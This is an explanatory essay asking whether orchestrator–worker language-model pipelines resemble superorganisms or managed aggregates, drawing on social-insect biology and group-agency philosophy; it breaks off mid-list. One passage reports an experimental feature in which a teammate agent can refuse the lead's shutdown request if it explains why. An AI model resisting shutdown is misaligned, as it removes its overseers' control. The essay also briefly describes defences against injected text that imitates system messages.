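# Orchestrator–worker language-model pipelines: organism-like wholes or managed aggregates?

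## What is an orchestrator–worker pipeline, and how does one run?

An orchestrator–worker pipeline is a group of AI agents in which one, the lead, splits a task into parts, gives them to the others, the workers, and combines what they send back into a single result. Many developers call the lead the "orchestrator" and the workers "subagents". *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the same arrangement. The lead decides how to split up each task, whereas in a fixed workflow a programmer sets the steps in advance. Coding tools now use workers to search large bodies of code, and Anthropic's Research feature uses them to follow several lines of a search at once, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

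From outside, an orchestrator–worker pipeline looks like a single thing because a request goes in and an answer comes out. Biologists treat some groups, such as honey-bee colonies, as organisms. Whether a directed group of agents can be described in a similar way, or is only a set of separate programs under good management, depends largely on what the agents pass to one another during a run.

### Agents, tokens and context windows

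A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of a sequence. By itself it only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it carries out the actions specified in that text. For example, the model might write a search query in a format the software recognises. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then processes everything so far and writes the next step. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

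Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents simply as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) similarly define an agent as a language model plus software scaffolding, often in a cycle of planning, acting and observing. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means it produces text that would pass for planning if a person wrote it, and does not imply humanlike thought.

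Models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Developers usually pay by the token, often at different rates for input and output. Output includes the reasoning tokens that some models produce before the visible answer.

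The context window is all the text a model can take into account while it writes, including its own response. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Instructions, user messages, documents, search results and earlier replies all take up space in the window, and they accumulate because each round of the conversation includes everything before it. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists the window for Claude Fable 5.2 as a million tokens, or about 750,000 words.

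As a model's context window fills, the model recalls the contents less accurately, an effect developers call context rot. Anthropic attributes this to the transformer architecture that most models use. A transformer relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and the model captures these relationships less well as *n* grows. The decline is gradual.

### One run, step by step

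Suppose a user asks for a comparison of battery-recycling law in Canada, Chile, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. This example is invented, but its proportions are close to those Anthropic reports for real systems.

The lead reads the request and any earlier conversation with the user, then makes a plan. Here it assigns two countries to each of three workers. It could instead have given each worker one legal question, such as who pays for collection, to answer for all six countries, but then all three would have had to read the same six sets of statutes. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends dividing work by the material each agent needs, which supports the split by country. The drawback is that each worker compares only its own two countries, so the lead has to make the other comparisons.

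Next the lead writes each worker a brief, the worker's starting instructions. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, which documents workers in its coding tool Claude Code, explains that a worker normally begins with a fresh context window. It receives standing instructions for its role, usually some project-wide notes, and the brief, but it does not see the user's conversation with the lead or the files the lead has already read. If the user said earlier that only car batteries matter, the workers will know this only if the lead includes it in their briefs. In a usable brief, the lead might ask the worker on Canada and Chile for the current law on recycling car batteries in both countries, who must pay for collection, how much of the metal recyclers must recover and what the penalties are, with official texts as the preferred sources and a limit of 1,100 words.

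The lead then starts all three workers at once. Claude Code runs them in the background by default, up to 20 at a time, and refuses to start another until one finishes. Each worker searches and reads in its own loop, hitting dead ends and repeating searches. By the end it has read 150,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel.

Each worker sends the lead a return report that condenses what it has read. In the example, each report is 1,500 tokens long, or a little over 1,100 words. Anthropic gives a similar ratio for actual systems, where a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. The searches, statutes and abandoned lines of research stay in the worker's own window. The three workers in the example read 450,000 tokens in total and send back 4,500, or 1% of that amount.

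After reading the reports, the lead decides whether it has enough information. If the report on Chile leaves out the penalties, the lead can start a new worker or resume the one that read the Chilean sources, since the software keeps that worker's full history. Once it has enough, it writes the comparison. OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows much the same steps. According to OpenAI, it starts the agents, passes on follow-up instructions, waits for all the results and returns one consolidated response. The lead also has to reconcile the reports. In a programming example from OpenAI, three agents review the same code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests, and the request includes an instruction to settle duplicate or conflicting findings before writing the review.

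Messages from the lead to a worker carry different authority from those a worker sends back. In Claude Code, a worker treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction, including changes of course partway through the task. A worker's report reaches the lead as output, and instructions inside it carry no authority from the user. The software also scans reports for text that imitates its own system messages, since a worker may have picked up such text from a web page. Neither the lead nor a worker can change another agent's permissions, and only the user or the permission system can approve a restricted action.

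The 450,000 tokens would fit easily in a single million-token window, but splitting them among three workers saves time, because the workers read simultaneously, and can limit context rot. The number of token pairs gives a rough sense of the second benefit. One window of 450,000 tokens contains roughly 200 billion pairs, while three windows of 150,000 contain 22.5 billion each, or about 67 billion in total, a third as many. Most of the missing pairs would have been useless, but they include every pair that joins a passage in one worker's sources to a passage in another's. No model reads the Canadian statute alongside the Japanese one, so the lead has to connect the two using only the 4,500 tokens of summary in its window.

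The lead has the user's request, the plan and the division of labour, but very little of the evidence. Each worker has a third of the evidence in full, but may not have been told why the user wants the comparison or that two other workers exist. Reid and colleagues observe that delegates in general mostly cannot see the full task, and they conclude that a lead which splits a task badly or picks the wrong specialist harms all the work that follows. The workers are poorly placed to detect the mistake, and the lead cannot check a surprising claim about Indian law without opening the source itself or having a worker look again.

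Findings that concern more than one worker also have to go through the lead. If the worker covering Japan and South Korea learns of a rule about batteries from Germany, the lead must notice that it matters to the worker covering Germany and India and pass it on. Anthropic warns that details often disappear after several such handoffs.

Claude Code has an exception to this division of knowledge, called a fork. A fork is a worker that inherits the lead's entire conversation and runs on the same model with the same instructions, so it starts out knowing the task as well as the lead does. What it reads after that stays in its own context window, and only its final result goes back to the lead.

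### Teams, trees and groups without a lead

Each worker in the example exists for one subtask and stops after reporting. Anthropic calls this design orchestrator–subagent and lists it as one of five patterns for coordinating agents. The other four differ from it mainly in how long workers last and what routes information between them.

In an agent team, a coordinator starts workers that keep running across many assignments and take their tasks from a shared queue. Because they persist, workers can become familiar with their part of the work. In Anthropic's example, a team moves a large program from one software framework to another, and each worker gets to know the part it is converting. In the recycling-law example, the worker on Germany and India would still be running when an amendment passed a month later, with its earlier reading available.

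How firmly a coordinator directs such a team depends on the product. In the April 2026 description, teammates work on their own and cannot easily share what they find along the way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature, describes teams in which much of the direction comes from outside the lead. Teammates write to each other directly through mailboxes, may pick their own next task from the list, and can take instructions straight from the user. When a teammate submits a plan for approval, the software approves it at once in the lead's name, without the lead reviewing it. A teammate can also refuse the lead's request to shut down if it gives an explanation.

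Workers may also have workers of their own, forming a tree. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default, and workers in the lowest layer do their work themselves. Each added layer condenses the evidence further. If each of the three workers on recycling law hands its reading to three more workers, who each read 150,000 tokens and return 1,500, the nine readers at the bottom take in 1.35 million tokens. Each worker in the middle receives 4,500 tokens and sends up 1,500, so the lead still reads 4,500, now a third of 1% of the evidence.

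The generator–verifier pattern needs only two agents. The generator produces a draft, and the verifier checks it against set criteria and returns it with comments until it passes or reaches the limit on rounds. Neither has to be a lead agent, though a lead can be the generator. Anthropic warns that a verifier without explicit criteria will approve whatever it gets.

In a message-bus design, no single agent plans for everyone. Agents publish messages under topics and subscribe to the topics they need, and a router delivers the messages. The worker on Japan and South Korea would publish its finding about German batteries under "imports", and every subscriber to that topic would receive it without a lead agent having to notice the connection. New agents can join without changes to the existing ones. But if the router misfiles or drops a message, the system keeps running and the missing finding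 goes unnoticed.

Shared-state systems have neither an orchestrator nor a router. The agents read and write a common database, file system or document, and each acts on what it finds there. Work begins when someone puts a question or dataset into the store. It ends at a time limit, when the agents stop producing new findings, or when an agent assigned to judge the answer finds it sufficient. Two agents may unknowingly investigate the same lead, or keep answering each other's notes while costs rise. This pattern matters for any claim about central direction because a shared record can produce order among agents that nobody directs. If one agent stops, the others continue, whereas an orchestrator–worker pipeline halts if its orchestrator fails.

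Reid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leaderless group by the agents' goals. In a collaborative swarm, the agents share one goal and divide it up by talking to each other. In a distributed task force, each agent has its own lasting job, as when a company runs separate agents for personnel, finance and computer support, and the agents coordinate only where their work connects. A lead greatly reduces communication compared with a swarm, since 20 workers under one lead need 20 channels, while 20 peers who all talk to one another need 190.

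Developers often mix the patterns. Anthropic recommends starting with a lead and workers for most purposes, and it describes a common hybrid in which a lead runs the overall job while the agents on one closely connected part of it use a shared store. In what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows, a script rather than a model holds the plan and starts the workers. The same nine readers could work under a script, send back the same reports and contribute to the same answer, and hardly anyone would call a script and the programs it launches a single being. A language model in the script's place reads the whole task, judges the reports and changes the plan, which raises the question of whether direction from one point makes these agents one thing.

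## What separates an organism from a managed aggregate?

For more than a century, biologists have asked when a group of organisms counts as a single organism, mostly in studying insects. In 1911 the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler described the ant colony as an organism. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes his comparison of the colony's castes to an animal's tissues, and of the queen, who carries the potential of every kind of ant, to the egg. *Revising the Superorganism* lists his reasons: a colony acts as a cohesive unit, persists over time without dissolving or merging with its neighbours, goes through its own development, and in some species is the unit that reproduces. Biologists came to call such a colony a superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms.

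A lead agent and its workers fail half of Wheeler's list. They neither develop nor reproduce, and many such groups last only as long as one request. These failures would rule them out as organisms if every item on the list were essential, but David Queller and Joan Strassmann, evolutionary biologists who study social insects and slime moulds, argued that most of the usual items are not.

### Cooperation and conflict as separate scales

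In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) proposed defining organisms by near-unanimous cooperation. On their account, all organisms came from groups of simpler units that now cooperate closely, with almost no conflict. Cells joined to form bodies, and in some lineages insects joined to form colonies. *The ‘Cell State’ Revived?*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, quotes their short definition of an organism, "a unit with high cooperation and low conflict among its parts".

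The definition omits much of what textbooks include. According to *Beyond society*, an organism need not be physically continuous or indivisible, its parts need not be close relatives or members of one species, and it need not grow from a single cell. Queller and Strassmann give examples in a set of lecture slides, *What is an organism?*. A honey-bee colony has no skin around it, a lichen combines a fungus with a partner of another species, and in some anglerfish the male fuses with an unrelated female. If Queller and Strassmann are right, a group of AI agents can't be ruled out as organism-like just because the agents run as separate programs or may run on different models.

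Queller and Strassmann put cooperation and conflict on separate axes, though people tend to treat them as opposites. In *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), Rice University's announcement of their paper, Strassmann explains that the opposite of high cooperation is the absence of cooperation. Two strangers reading on a train, for example, neither help each other nor quarrel. The two axes divide groups into organisms, societies, simple groups and competitors. The table below adds a dairy herd to Queller and Strassmann's cases.

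| Group | Cooperation among the parts | Actual conflict | Region of the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a mouse | very high | very low | organism |
| Honey-bee colony | very high | low | organism |
| Slug of starving slime-mould cells | high | fairly low | organism |
| Human city | high | high | society |
| Clone of ordinary aphids | low | low | simple group |
| Dairy herd | low | fairly low | simple group |
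| Lion and gazelle | none | high | competitors |

The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is unusual among the organisms in the table because it spends much of its life as separate cells. While bacteria are plentiful, each amoeba hunts alone. When food runs out, the cells gather into a slug that crawls, and some of them die forming a stalk that lifts the others to where they can disperse. The cells in a slug can come from different lineages, and slugs with more internal conflict travel less well.

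Queller and Strassmann do not class a city as an organism, despite the enormous amount of cooperation it needs, because it is "far too full of conflicts". In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) judges human societies more favourably, using different measures: size, specialisation and whether members could survive apart from the group. The largest political unit has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Palaeolithic bands had perhaps two to four distinct roles, while a current American list has 5,412 occupations. Carmel judges that people have been nearly inseparable from their societies since the first Mesopotamian city-states, and proposes that humanity is becoming a higher-level individual. However, Carmel does not measure conflict. Citizens of a modern state could hardly live without one another, yet they still sue, cheat and fight one another, so a measure of dependence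 cannot replace a measure of conflict.

The herd fails on the other axis, cooperation. Cows on a dairy farm eat, rest and go to the milking parlour on a timetable, and they produce large, regular amounts of milk. Hardly any of this comes from cooperation among the cows, since each would give about as much milk if the others were on another farm. They squabble over rank and feed, but only modestly. Better management raises the yield but doesn't change the herd's position on the chart, because the farmer coordinates the cows without any cow doing more for another.

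Both axes are continuous, so a group can be more or less of an organism. Strassmann and Queller (2010), in *The social organism*, accept that some conflict may remain inside an organism, and they liken its parts to a parliament with parties that have different interests and committees that do particular jobs. They set no threshold at which a society becomes an organism. The working standard in *Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann, 2016) is that a doubtful case should show roughly as much cooperation and as little conflict as accepted organisms do. Extensive interaction is not enough. The malaria parasite and its human host affect each other's physiology in countless ways, but few biologists would call the pair one organism, because much of what the parasite does thwarts the host. Similarly, heavy message traffic between agents shows that they interact but doesn't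 establish whether they work together.

### Conflict of interest and open conflict

Conflict needs a stricter definition here than in ordinary speech. *Evolutionary Conflict* (Queller and Strassmann, 2018) starts from the joint phenotype, a trait or outcome that two parties can both affect. When a cheetah chases an impala, the joint phenotype is whether the impala's flesh stays alive. Potential conflict, or a conflict of interest, exists when natural selection should favour pushing the outcome one way in one party and the opposite way in the other. If *z* is the outcome and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the reproductive success of the two parties, there is potential conflict at values of *z* where cov(*w*₁, *z*) and cov(*w*₂, *z*) have opposite signs. Actual conflict is behaviour in which two individuals push the outcome in opposite directions because their ancestors had such a conflict of interest.

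Honey-bee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Whose sons a worker should favour depends on relatedness, a measure of shared genes. Her relatedness is 1/2 to her own son and 1/4 to a son of the queen, so she gains by laying eggs. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If *n* males father equal shares of the workers, it averages 1/8 + 1/(4*n*). This is 3/8 with one mate, which is more than 1/4, and 0.15 with ten mates, which is less. Honey-bee queens mate with many males, so each worker also gains by stopping her nestmates from laying.

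In some insect colonies, workers destroy one another's eggs, so few of them produce sons that survive. Biologists call this worker policing, and Francis Ratnieks worked out its evolutionary logic in 1988. The workers' interests still diverge, but this barely disturbs the colony's work. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines conflict resolution as any process that, over evolutionary time, reduces the productivity a group loses to actual conflict, and worker policing is a leading example.

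Conflict can also stay potential because no member can act on it. In a colony whose queen has mated several times, a worker would gain by raising her full sisters as new queens rather than her half-sisters. Bourke explains that this conflict never becomes actual because workers cannot tell the two apart inside the nest. A group may therefore lack open conflict because its members lack information, and conflict could begin if what they know changes.

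Queller and Strassmann do not count it as conflict when one gene overshoots the best value of a trait and another brings it back, since selection would favour the same value for both genes. They also exclude trade-offs, such as a cheetah's need for both muscle and brain. They compare a trade-off to Hamlet's indecision and a conflict to his fight with his uncle.

Queller and Strassmann judge whether something is an organism only by the actual cooperation and conflict among its parts. Relatedness, mutual dependence and shared reproduction help explain why the parts cooperate and avoid conflict, but are not themselves criteria for being an organism.

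### Rival tests

That last choice is open to objection, because a group might behave well for reasons that have nothing to do with its being a unit. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, published in 2009 like *Beyond society*, ask for something harder to meet: natural selection must have shaped the group for the group's own reproduction, as it shapes a body. They start from the Price equation, which splits the effect of selection on any heritable trait in two:

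E(Δ*p*) = cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + E[cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ)]

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the genetic score of individual *j* in group *i* for some trait, *w*ᵢⱼ is its expected number of surviving offspring, and *p*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ are the group averages. The left side is the expected change in the trait. The first term on the right is selection between groups, which is large if groups with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is selection within groups, as when selfish members have more offspring than generous members of the same group.

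Gardner and Grafen then treat the group as if it were an agent choosing its own traits to maximise its reproduction, and they test six links between this picture and the genetics. For example, if every group is doing as well as it can, no gene should change in frequency, and if all groups do equally badly, some rare variant should be able to spread. All six links hold for groups of genetically identical members, as they do for single organisms. Four hold when members differ genetically but have equal expectations of reproducing. The other two fail because a better kind of group may need several rare variants together, which may not occur in the same group. None of the six holds when members differ genetically and also compete.

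Gardner and Grafen conclude that a sterile caste is neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. They also argue that policing cannot be an adaptation of the colony, because it has to be in place before the colony can have adaptations, and that it must be explained by the interests of the individual workers that do it. A feature that makes a group more productive is a group adaptation only if selection favoured it for that effect. High productivity is therefore no reason to call a well-run group, such as a dairy herd, a unit.

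The model in that paper had no separate castes. Twyman and Gardner (2026) added them in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, which models colonies with one egg-laying queen and sterile workers. The colony's traits depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both, and all six links hold in every version. When workers' genes matter, however, the workers must be at least distantly related to the queen, because otherwise their useful genes are not passed on. If the workers can also reproduce, or the colony has several reproducing queens, all six links fail. Twyman and Gardner note that complete reproductive monopoly by a single queen is rare, and that biologists have described it only in some stingless bees and some ants. Honey-bees therefore fall slightly short of the model's conditions, although Gardner and Grafen think that policing brings them close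 enough for the idea to be useful.

Another objection to Queller and Strassmann's chart is that it places each group at a single point, while many groups move over time, as Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) argue in *Contextual organismality*. When a honey-bee colony reproduces, rival young queens fight to the death, and the group has much conflict and little cooperation during that period. Once a single queen remains, the colony becomes harmonious. Bacteria alternate between swimming freely and living in dense films, where they share what they secrete. The same signal, crowding, leads some species to build a film and others to leave it.

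One proposal is that an organism is a group whose cooperation survives changes of circumstance. A human body qualifies, since pregnancy and autoimmune disease increase the conflict within it without putting its status as an organism in doubt. The proposal is useful because it lets us test a group by checking whether its cooperation holds under different conditions. Ratnieks and Hudson Kern Reeve advised saying that honey-bee foraging shows the properties of a superorganism, rather than calling the whole colony one. This wording allows for a group that is integrated for one task and divided over another.

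Biologists disagree about how much conflict mattered when new levels of organism arose. In a 2022 book, the biologist Jacobus Boomsma argued that it played little part. He relies on Hamilton's rule, under which helping to raise siblings spreads if *b* × *r*(sib) > *c* × *r*(off). Here *b* is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, and *c* is the number of offspring it gives up. The two *r* terms are the helper's relatedness to its siblings and to its offspring. If a mother and father pair for life, both values of *r* are 1/2 and cancel. Helping then spreads whenever *b* exceeds *c*, and mother and daughter have no conflict over it.

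Bourke accepts the equality but denies that it covers everything. Cells in a young body are clones, with a relatedness of 1 to one another's descendants, so no decision can set their interests against each other. In a family, however, mother and daughters may agree about helping and still conflict over who replaces the queen, since the daughter who succeeds her will raise her own young while the sisters raise nieces and nephews. Even the peaceful origin of bodies depended on cells having already controlled selfish DNA and the rivalry between the nucleus and the mitochondria. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, a 2024 overview, contains a similar complaint that researchers have often played conflict down. Bourke has the stronger argument, at least for anyone who wants to know whether a group will hold together, because a group that starts in harmony may not stay that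 way, and where no conflict shows, something may have removed it earlier.

### Do superorganisms have a centre?

None of these tests involves a leader. Twyman and Gardner do use the term "queen control", but they mean that the queen's genes determine the colony's traits, which is not evidence that she directs the other members' work. Experiments are needed to find out whether she does.

A directing queen seemed most likely in small wasp colonies, where she can reach every member in a few steps. In the 1980s Reeve and George Gamboa studied *Polistes fuscatus*, a North American paper wasp. The queen was the most active wasp on the nest, and when they removed her, the others became less active and less synchronized. Reeve and Gamboa concluded that she acts as the colony's pacemaker, and they described her role in foraging as that of a regulator in a feedback system.

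Raghavendra Gadagkar and colleagues removed queens from colonies of *Ropalidia marginata*, a wasp that also lives in small groups. The queen of this species is docile and seldom interacts with the others, and foraging continued much as before. The workers seem to regulate one another through dominance behaviour, and those that receive more of it forage more. Only the queen lays eggs, so a colony can centralise reproduction without centralising work. The result from *P. fuscatus* does not hold for its whole genus either. In 2006 a team that included Queller and Strassmann tested two other species of *Polistes* and concluded that the queen is not a pacemaker in either. Removing a queen for a short time cannot rule out slower influences, such as chemical traces she leaves on the nest, but it fairly tests whether the colony needs her from hour to hour.

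The case for a director is even weaker in large colonies. Deborah Gordon spent decades studying red harvester ants in the Arizona desert. Their queen lives deep underground and lays eggs. A forager waits near the nest entrance and goes out after enough brief contacts with ants returning with seeds. When seeds are easy to find, ants return sooner, so contacts are more frequent and more foragers leave. No ant knows how much food the colony has or how many others are out.

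Thomas Seeley found comparable arrangements in honey-bees. A forager returning with nectar has to find a younger bee to take it from her. If she finds one quickly, she is likely to do a dance that sends more bees to the flowers. If the search takes long, she does a different dance, which brings in more bees to receive nectar. The hive balances collecting and processing although no bee compares the two. When a swarm needs a new home, several hundred scouts inspect holes and advertise them by dancing, longer for better ones, and the swarm leaves once enough scouts have gathered at one site. The queen travels with the swarm but does not choose the site. In one set of trials, on an island with few natural holes, Seeley offered swarms one good box and four mediocre ones, and they chose the good box four times out of five.

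Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, cite ant trails and bee dances as ways a colony reaches sensible foraging decisions from information that its members hold privately. The honey-bee queen affects her colony through chemical signals, which among other things inhibit egg-laying by workers, but she has no part in deciding who forages or where.

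The best-known superorganisms are highly integrated but almost undirected. A herd can have plenty of direction and little integration, while animals with brains have both. Queller and Strassmann rank both whales and redwoods high among organisms, though a whale has a brain and a redwood has none. Having a leader is therefore almost no evidence about whether a group is a single organism, and an orchestrator–worker pipeline has to be judged on other evidence.

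### The managed aggregate

In a managed aggregate, a director arranges the joint output of separate units that do not together form a larger unit with interests or aims of its own. The economist Ludwig von Mises described such an arrangement in *Socialism*, where he contrasted organisation with organism. His example is a horse in harness, which goes on living as a horse, is as foreign to the cart as an engine is to a car, and may run away with it. In Mises's view, an organisation lasts only as long as the will that created it remains active. By contrast, when a honey-bee colony loses its queen, the workers raise a new one from a young larva and the colony goes on.

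The units of a managed aggregate must be separate, so that each could carry on as what it already was outside the arrangement, as a cow can on another farm. This excludes the cells of a liver. A director must arrange the units' output, which excludes aphids on a stem. The group must also have no aims of its own, which excludes a bee colony, where foraging, policing and choosing a home serve the colony without any individual having planned them. Some groups are neither organisms nor managed aggregates. A city, for example, is not a managed aggregate because nobody arranges its joint output, even though it has mayors, and it has too much internal conflict to be an organism.

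Some arrangements look more integrated than a herd but are not. Certain ants raid other nests and carry off the brood, which grow up to gather food for their captors and defend them. An observer who saw only this work would take the captives for members of the colony. Queller and Strassmann list the pairing of captors and captives as not organismal, because only some of the captives are fooled and others rebel. The captives' labour serves the captors' reproduction and does nothing for their own. Low conflict alone would not change that, and captives that never rebel are no more part of a shared enterprise than those that do.

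A directed group of AI agents differs from the farm in that the lead is one of the agents, whereas the farmer stands outside the herd. If we count the farmer and cows as one whole, the farm seems to aim at producing milk at a profit, but only the farmer has that aim. Likewise, a pipeline can appear to pursue a goal because the lead holds the goal and tells the workers what to do. An apparent aim of the whole is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline is organism-like until we know what would happen to that aim if the lead were replaced or went astray.

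### What carries over to agents that do not reproduce

Read strictly, Gardner and Grafen's test cannot apply to language-model agents, which have no offspring and no fitness in the biologist's sense, but it has a partial counterpart. A developer may try fifty configurations of lead, workers and briefs, keep the one that gives the best final answers and copy it for the next round. This is selection among whole groups. If the developer instead scored each worker on its own and kept the high scorers, a worker could gain by making its own report look good at the expense of the joint answer, which resembles selection within groups. The analogy is useful for designing incentives, but it does not make the surviving pipeline an organism, because the developer selects it to serve the developer's purpose, much as farmers do when they breed better herds.

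Running every agent on the same model is a poor reason to expect the harmony found among clones. In biology, relatedness produces harmony because copies of a gene gain from one another's success. Copies of a model do not gain from one another's success in that sense, and if one is instructed to cut a budget and another to spend it, their identical origin will not resolve the conflict. Shared training may give them similar habits, which is a reason to expect some agreement and also the same mistakes.

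The definition that transfers best from biology to pipelines is the one based on behaviour. Queller and Strassmann call theirs "atheoretical" because it identifies an organism by how its parts function together and brings in selection only afterwards, to explain it. Their definition is still partly biological, since it refers to parts that have *evolved* to cooperate, and they would presumably count a pipeline's good order as its designers' adaptation. But biologists already recognise units that do not reproduce as units. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* (Stencel and Wloch-Salamon, 2018) separates units of selection from units of cooperation. Its best example is a deep-sea vent tubeworm that loses its working gut as it matures and lives on energy supplied by bacteria inside it. Each generation of worms collects these bacteria from the surrounding water instead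 of inheriting them, so worm and bacteria are closely integrated but have no offspring in common. A pipeline that a program assembles anew for each request is therefore not ruled out as an organism simply because it does not reproduce as a unit.

The definition of actual conflict needs only a small adjustment for agents. The outcome that several parties can affect is the final answer, a shared file, or the use of a fixed token budget. Two agents are in conflict if each acts to push such an outcome in a direction that the other acts against, wherever their aims came from, such as training, a brief or text that one of them found on the web. The same exclusions apply. A verifier that sends back a faulty draft is not in conflict with the agent that wrote it, as long as both want a correct draft. Two workers that overwrite each other's changes because neither knew of the other are not in conflict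 either, since the overwriting was accidental. These distinctions matter when reading the log of a run, because coordination failures and conflicting aims can cause the same damage.

Bourke's cases are a reason not to infer too much from a lack of conflict. Workers that cannot see one another's output cannot come into conflict over it, much as bees that cannot recognise full sisters do not favour them. Agents may also cooperate because a developer trained them to, in which case any conflict arose and was resolved during training. The experiments that Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues recommend for living groups suit agents well, because an experimenter can change agents' circumstances at will, for example by cutting their budgets, letting them read one another's reports, or giving them conflicting briefs.

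From all this come three questions that evidence about real systems has to answer.

One test is whether the parts depend on one another and adjust to one another. Workers clearly depend on the lead, because a worker without a brief has nothing to do. It is harder to find a worker whose behaviour changes because of what another worker has learned, as a bee changes her dance when the receivers are busy. If each worker would produce the same report running alone on a different day, the pipeline resembles a managed aggregate, such as a herd, however good the combined answer. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that in the major evolutionary transitions the lower-level units tend to become simpler over time, and so less able to live alone. A worker agent, by contrast, is often a complete general-purpose model that could attempt the entire task.

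One test of whether a pipeline is organism-like is whether actual conflict between the lead and workers stays low. Evidence from easy conditions counts for little, so the test depends on how they behave when their instructions diverge, when resources are short, and when one of them would do better, by the standard it has been given, if the joint result were worse.

One question is whether the whole has aims that are not just the lead's. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to have aims, but some tests don't depend on resolving that disagreement. One can replace the lead mid-task and see whether the work keeps its direction, or let the lead drift from the user's request and see whether anything else in the group corrects it.

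## Is a directed pipeline one agent with tools, or a collective agent?

The pipeline that compares battery-recycling law in six countries has a lead and three workers, and it delivers one answer. There are three ways to describe what produced it. On the tool reading, the lead produced the answer and used the workers much as it might use a search engine. On the team reading, the four agents produced it together. On the group-agent reading, the pipeline is itself a fifth agent, with its own view of recycling law and its own aim of answering the user.

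All three readings depend on what an agent is. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the philosopher Christian List's definition, in which an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and List applies it to firms and courts as well as people. Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agents with List, describes a very simple agent in *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It has to find each bottle and adjust its approach and grip to the bottle's size and position. Pettit doesn't count a sunflower that turns towards the sun as an agent, because it adjusts to only one kind of change.

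### The lead and its tools

The argument for the tool reading runs as follows:

1. Something is a tool in an activity if an agent decides when to use it, sets its task and makes use of its output, while the thing itself has no aim for the activity as a whole.
2. Workers stand in this relation to the lead.
3. The lead is therefore the only agent whose aim the pipeline pursues.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the second premise some support. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, with a prompt going in and a response or a file coming out, but stumble when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This finding is about which arrangement works best, and it doesn't show that the agents are tools. A cook who takes a dinner order by telephone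 also receives a well-defined request and returns a well-defined result, but is still an agent.

By List's definition, a worker is as much an agent as the lead. The worker on Canada and Chile represents what the statutes contain, aims to fulfil its brief, and tries another search when one fails. It often runs on the same model as the lead. Receiving a prompt and returning a report doesn't make a worker a mere tool, because the user calls the lead in the same way. If it did, the lead would be a tool too, and the pipeline would contain no agents.

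La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) have a different reason for doubting that these systems contain several agents in the full sense. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, they apply the standard of multi-agent systems research, a field that was studying interacting programs decades before language models. By that standard, an intelligent agent is reactive, proactive and social. A reactive agent responds to changes around it, and a proactive one takes the initiative. A social agent can also reason about other agents' goals, negotiate with them and enlist their help. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models are reactive and proactive, but deny that they are social by nature. Developers train each model on its own to answer users, and prompts script its role. An orchestrator or fixed workflow then makes the models cooperate, so their interactions are a by-product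 of the initial instructions. The agents also rarely act at independent times. In a literature of more than 1,400 articles, La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly dealt with asynchronous agents.

Their argument is stronger evidence against the team reading than for the tool reading. A worker that shows initiative but no social ability is a poor colleague, but it is still an agent, whereas a hammer shows no initiative. Part of the argument is also out of date. In 2026 Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions about the same program, and 98% of the runs with its Mythos 5 model ended in a truce that all three accepted. Agents can hardly reach a truce without some grasp of what the others want. The point about orchestration still holds, however, because even a socially skilled worker can't negotiate with other workers if its brief doesn't mention them.

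Pettit gives a better reason to regard ordinary workers as instruments. A person who follows instructions only to earn a wage can still belong to a group agent, but must at least foresee that the work contributes to what the group does. If a worker's brief asks for a summary of the law in Canada and Chile but doesn't mention the comparison or the other two workers, that worker is an agent but not a member of a group agent. The tool reading is therefore wrong to deny that workers are agents, but often right that they function as tools.

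### A team under authority

The team reading has to explain how agents that act together differ from agents that merely act side by side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, John Searle located the difference in a special attitude, the "we-intention", without which there is only a heap of individual acts. Michael Bratman tried to manage with ordinary intentions, provided they connect in the right way. In a 1992 paper, Bratman picked out three features of shared cooperative activity, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman's later theory spells out the intentions behind these features. Roughly, you and I share an intention to paint a house if:

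- each of us intends that we paint it;
- each of us intends that we do so partly because of the other's intention, so that the intentions interlock;
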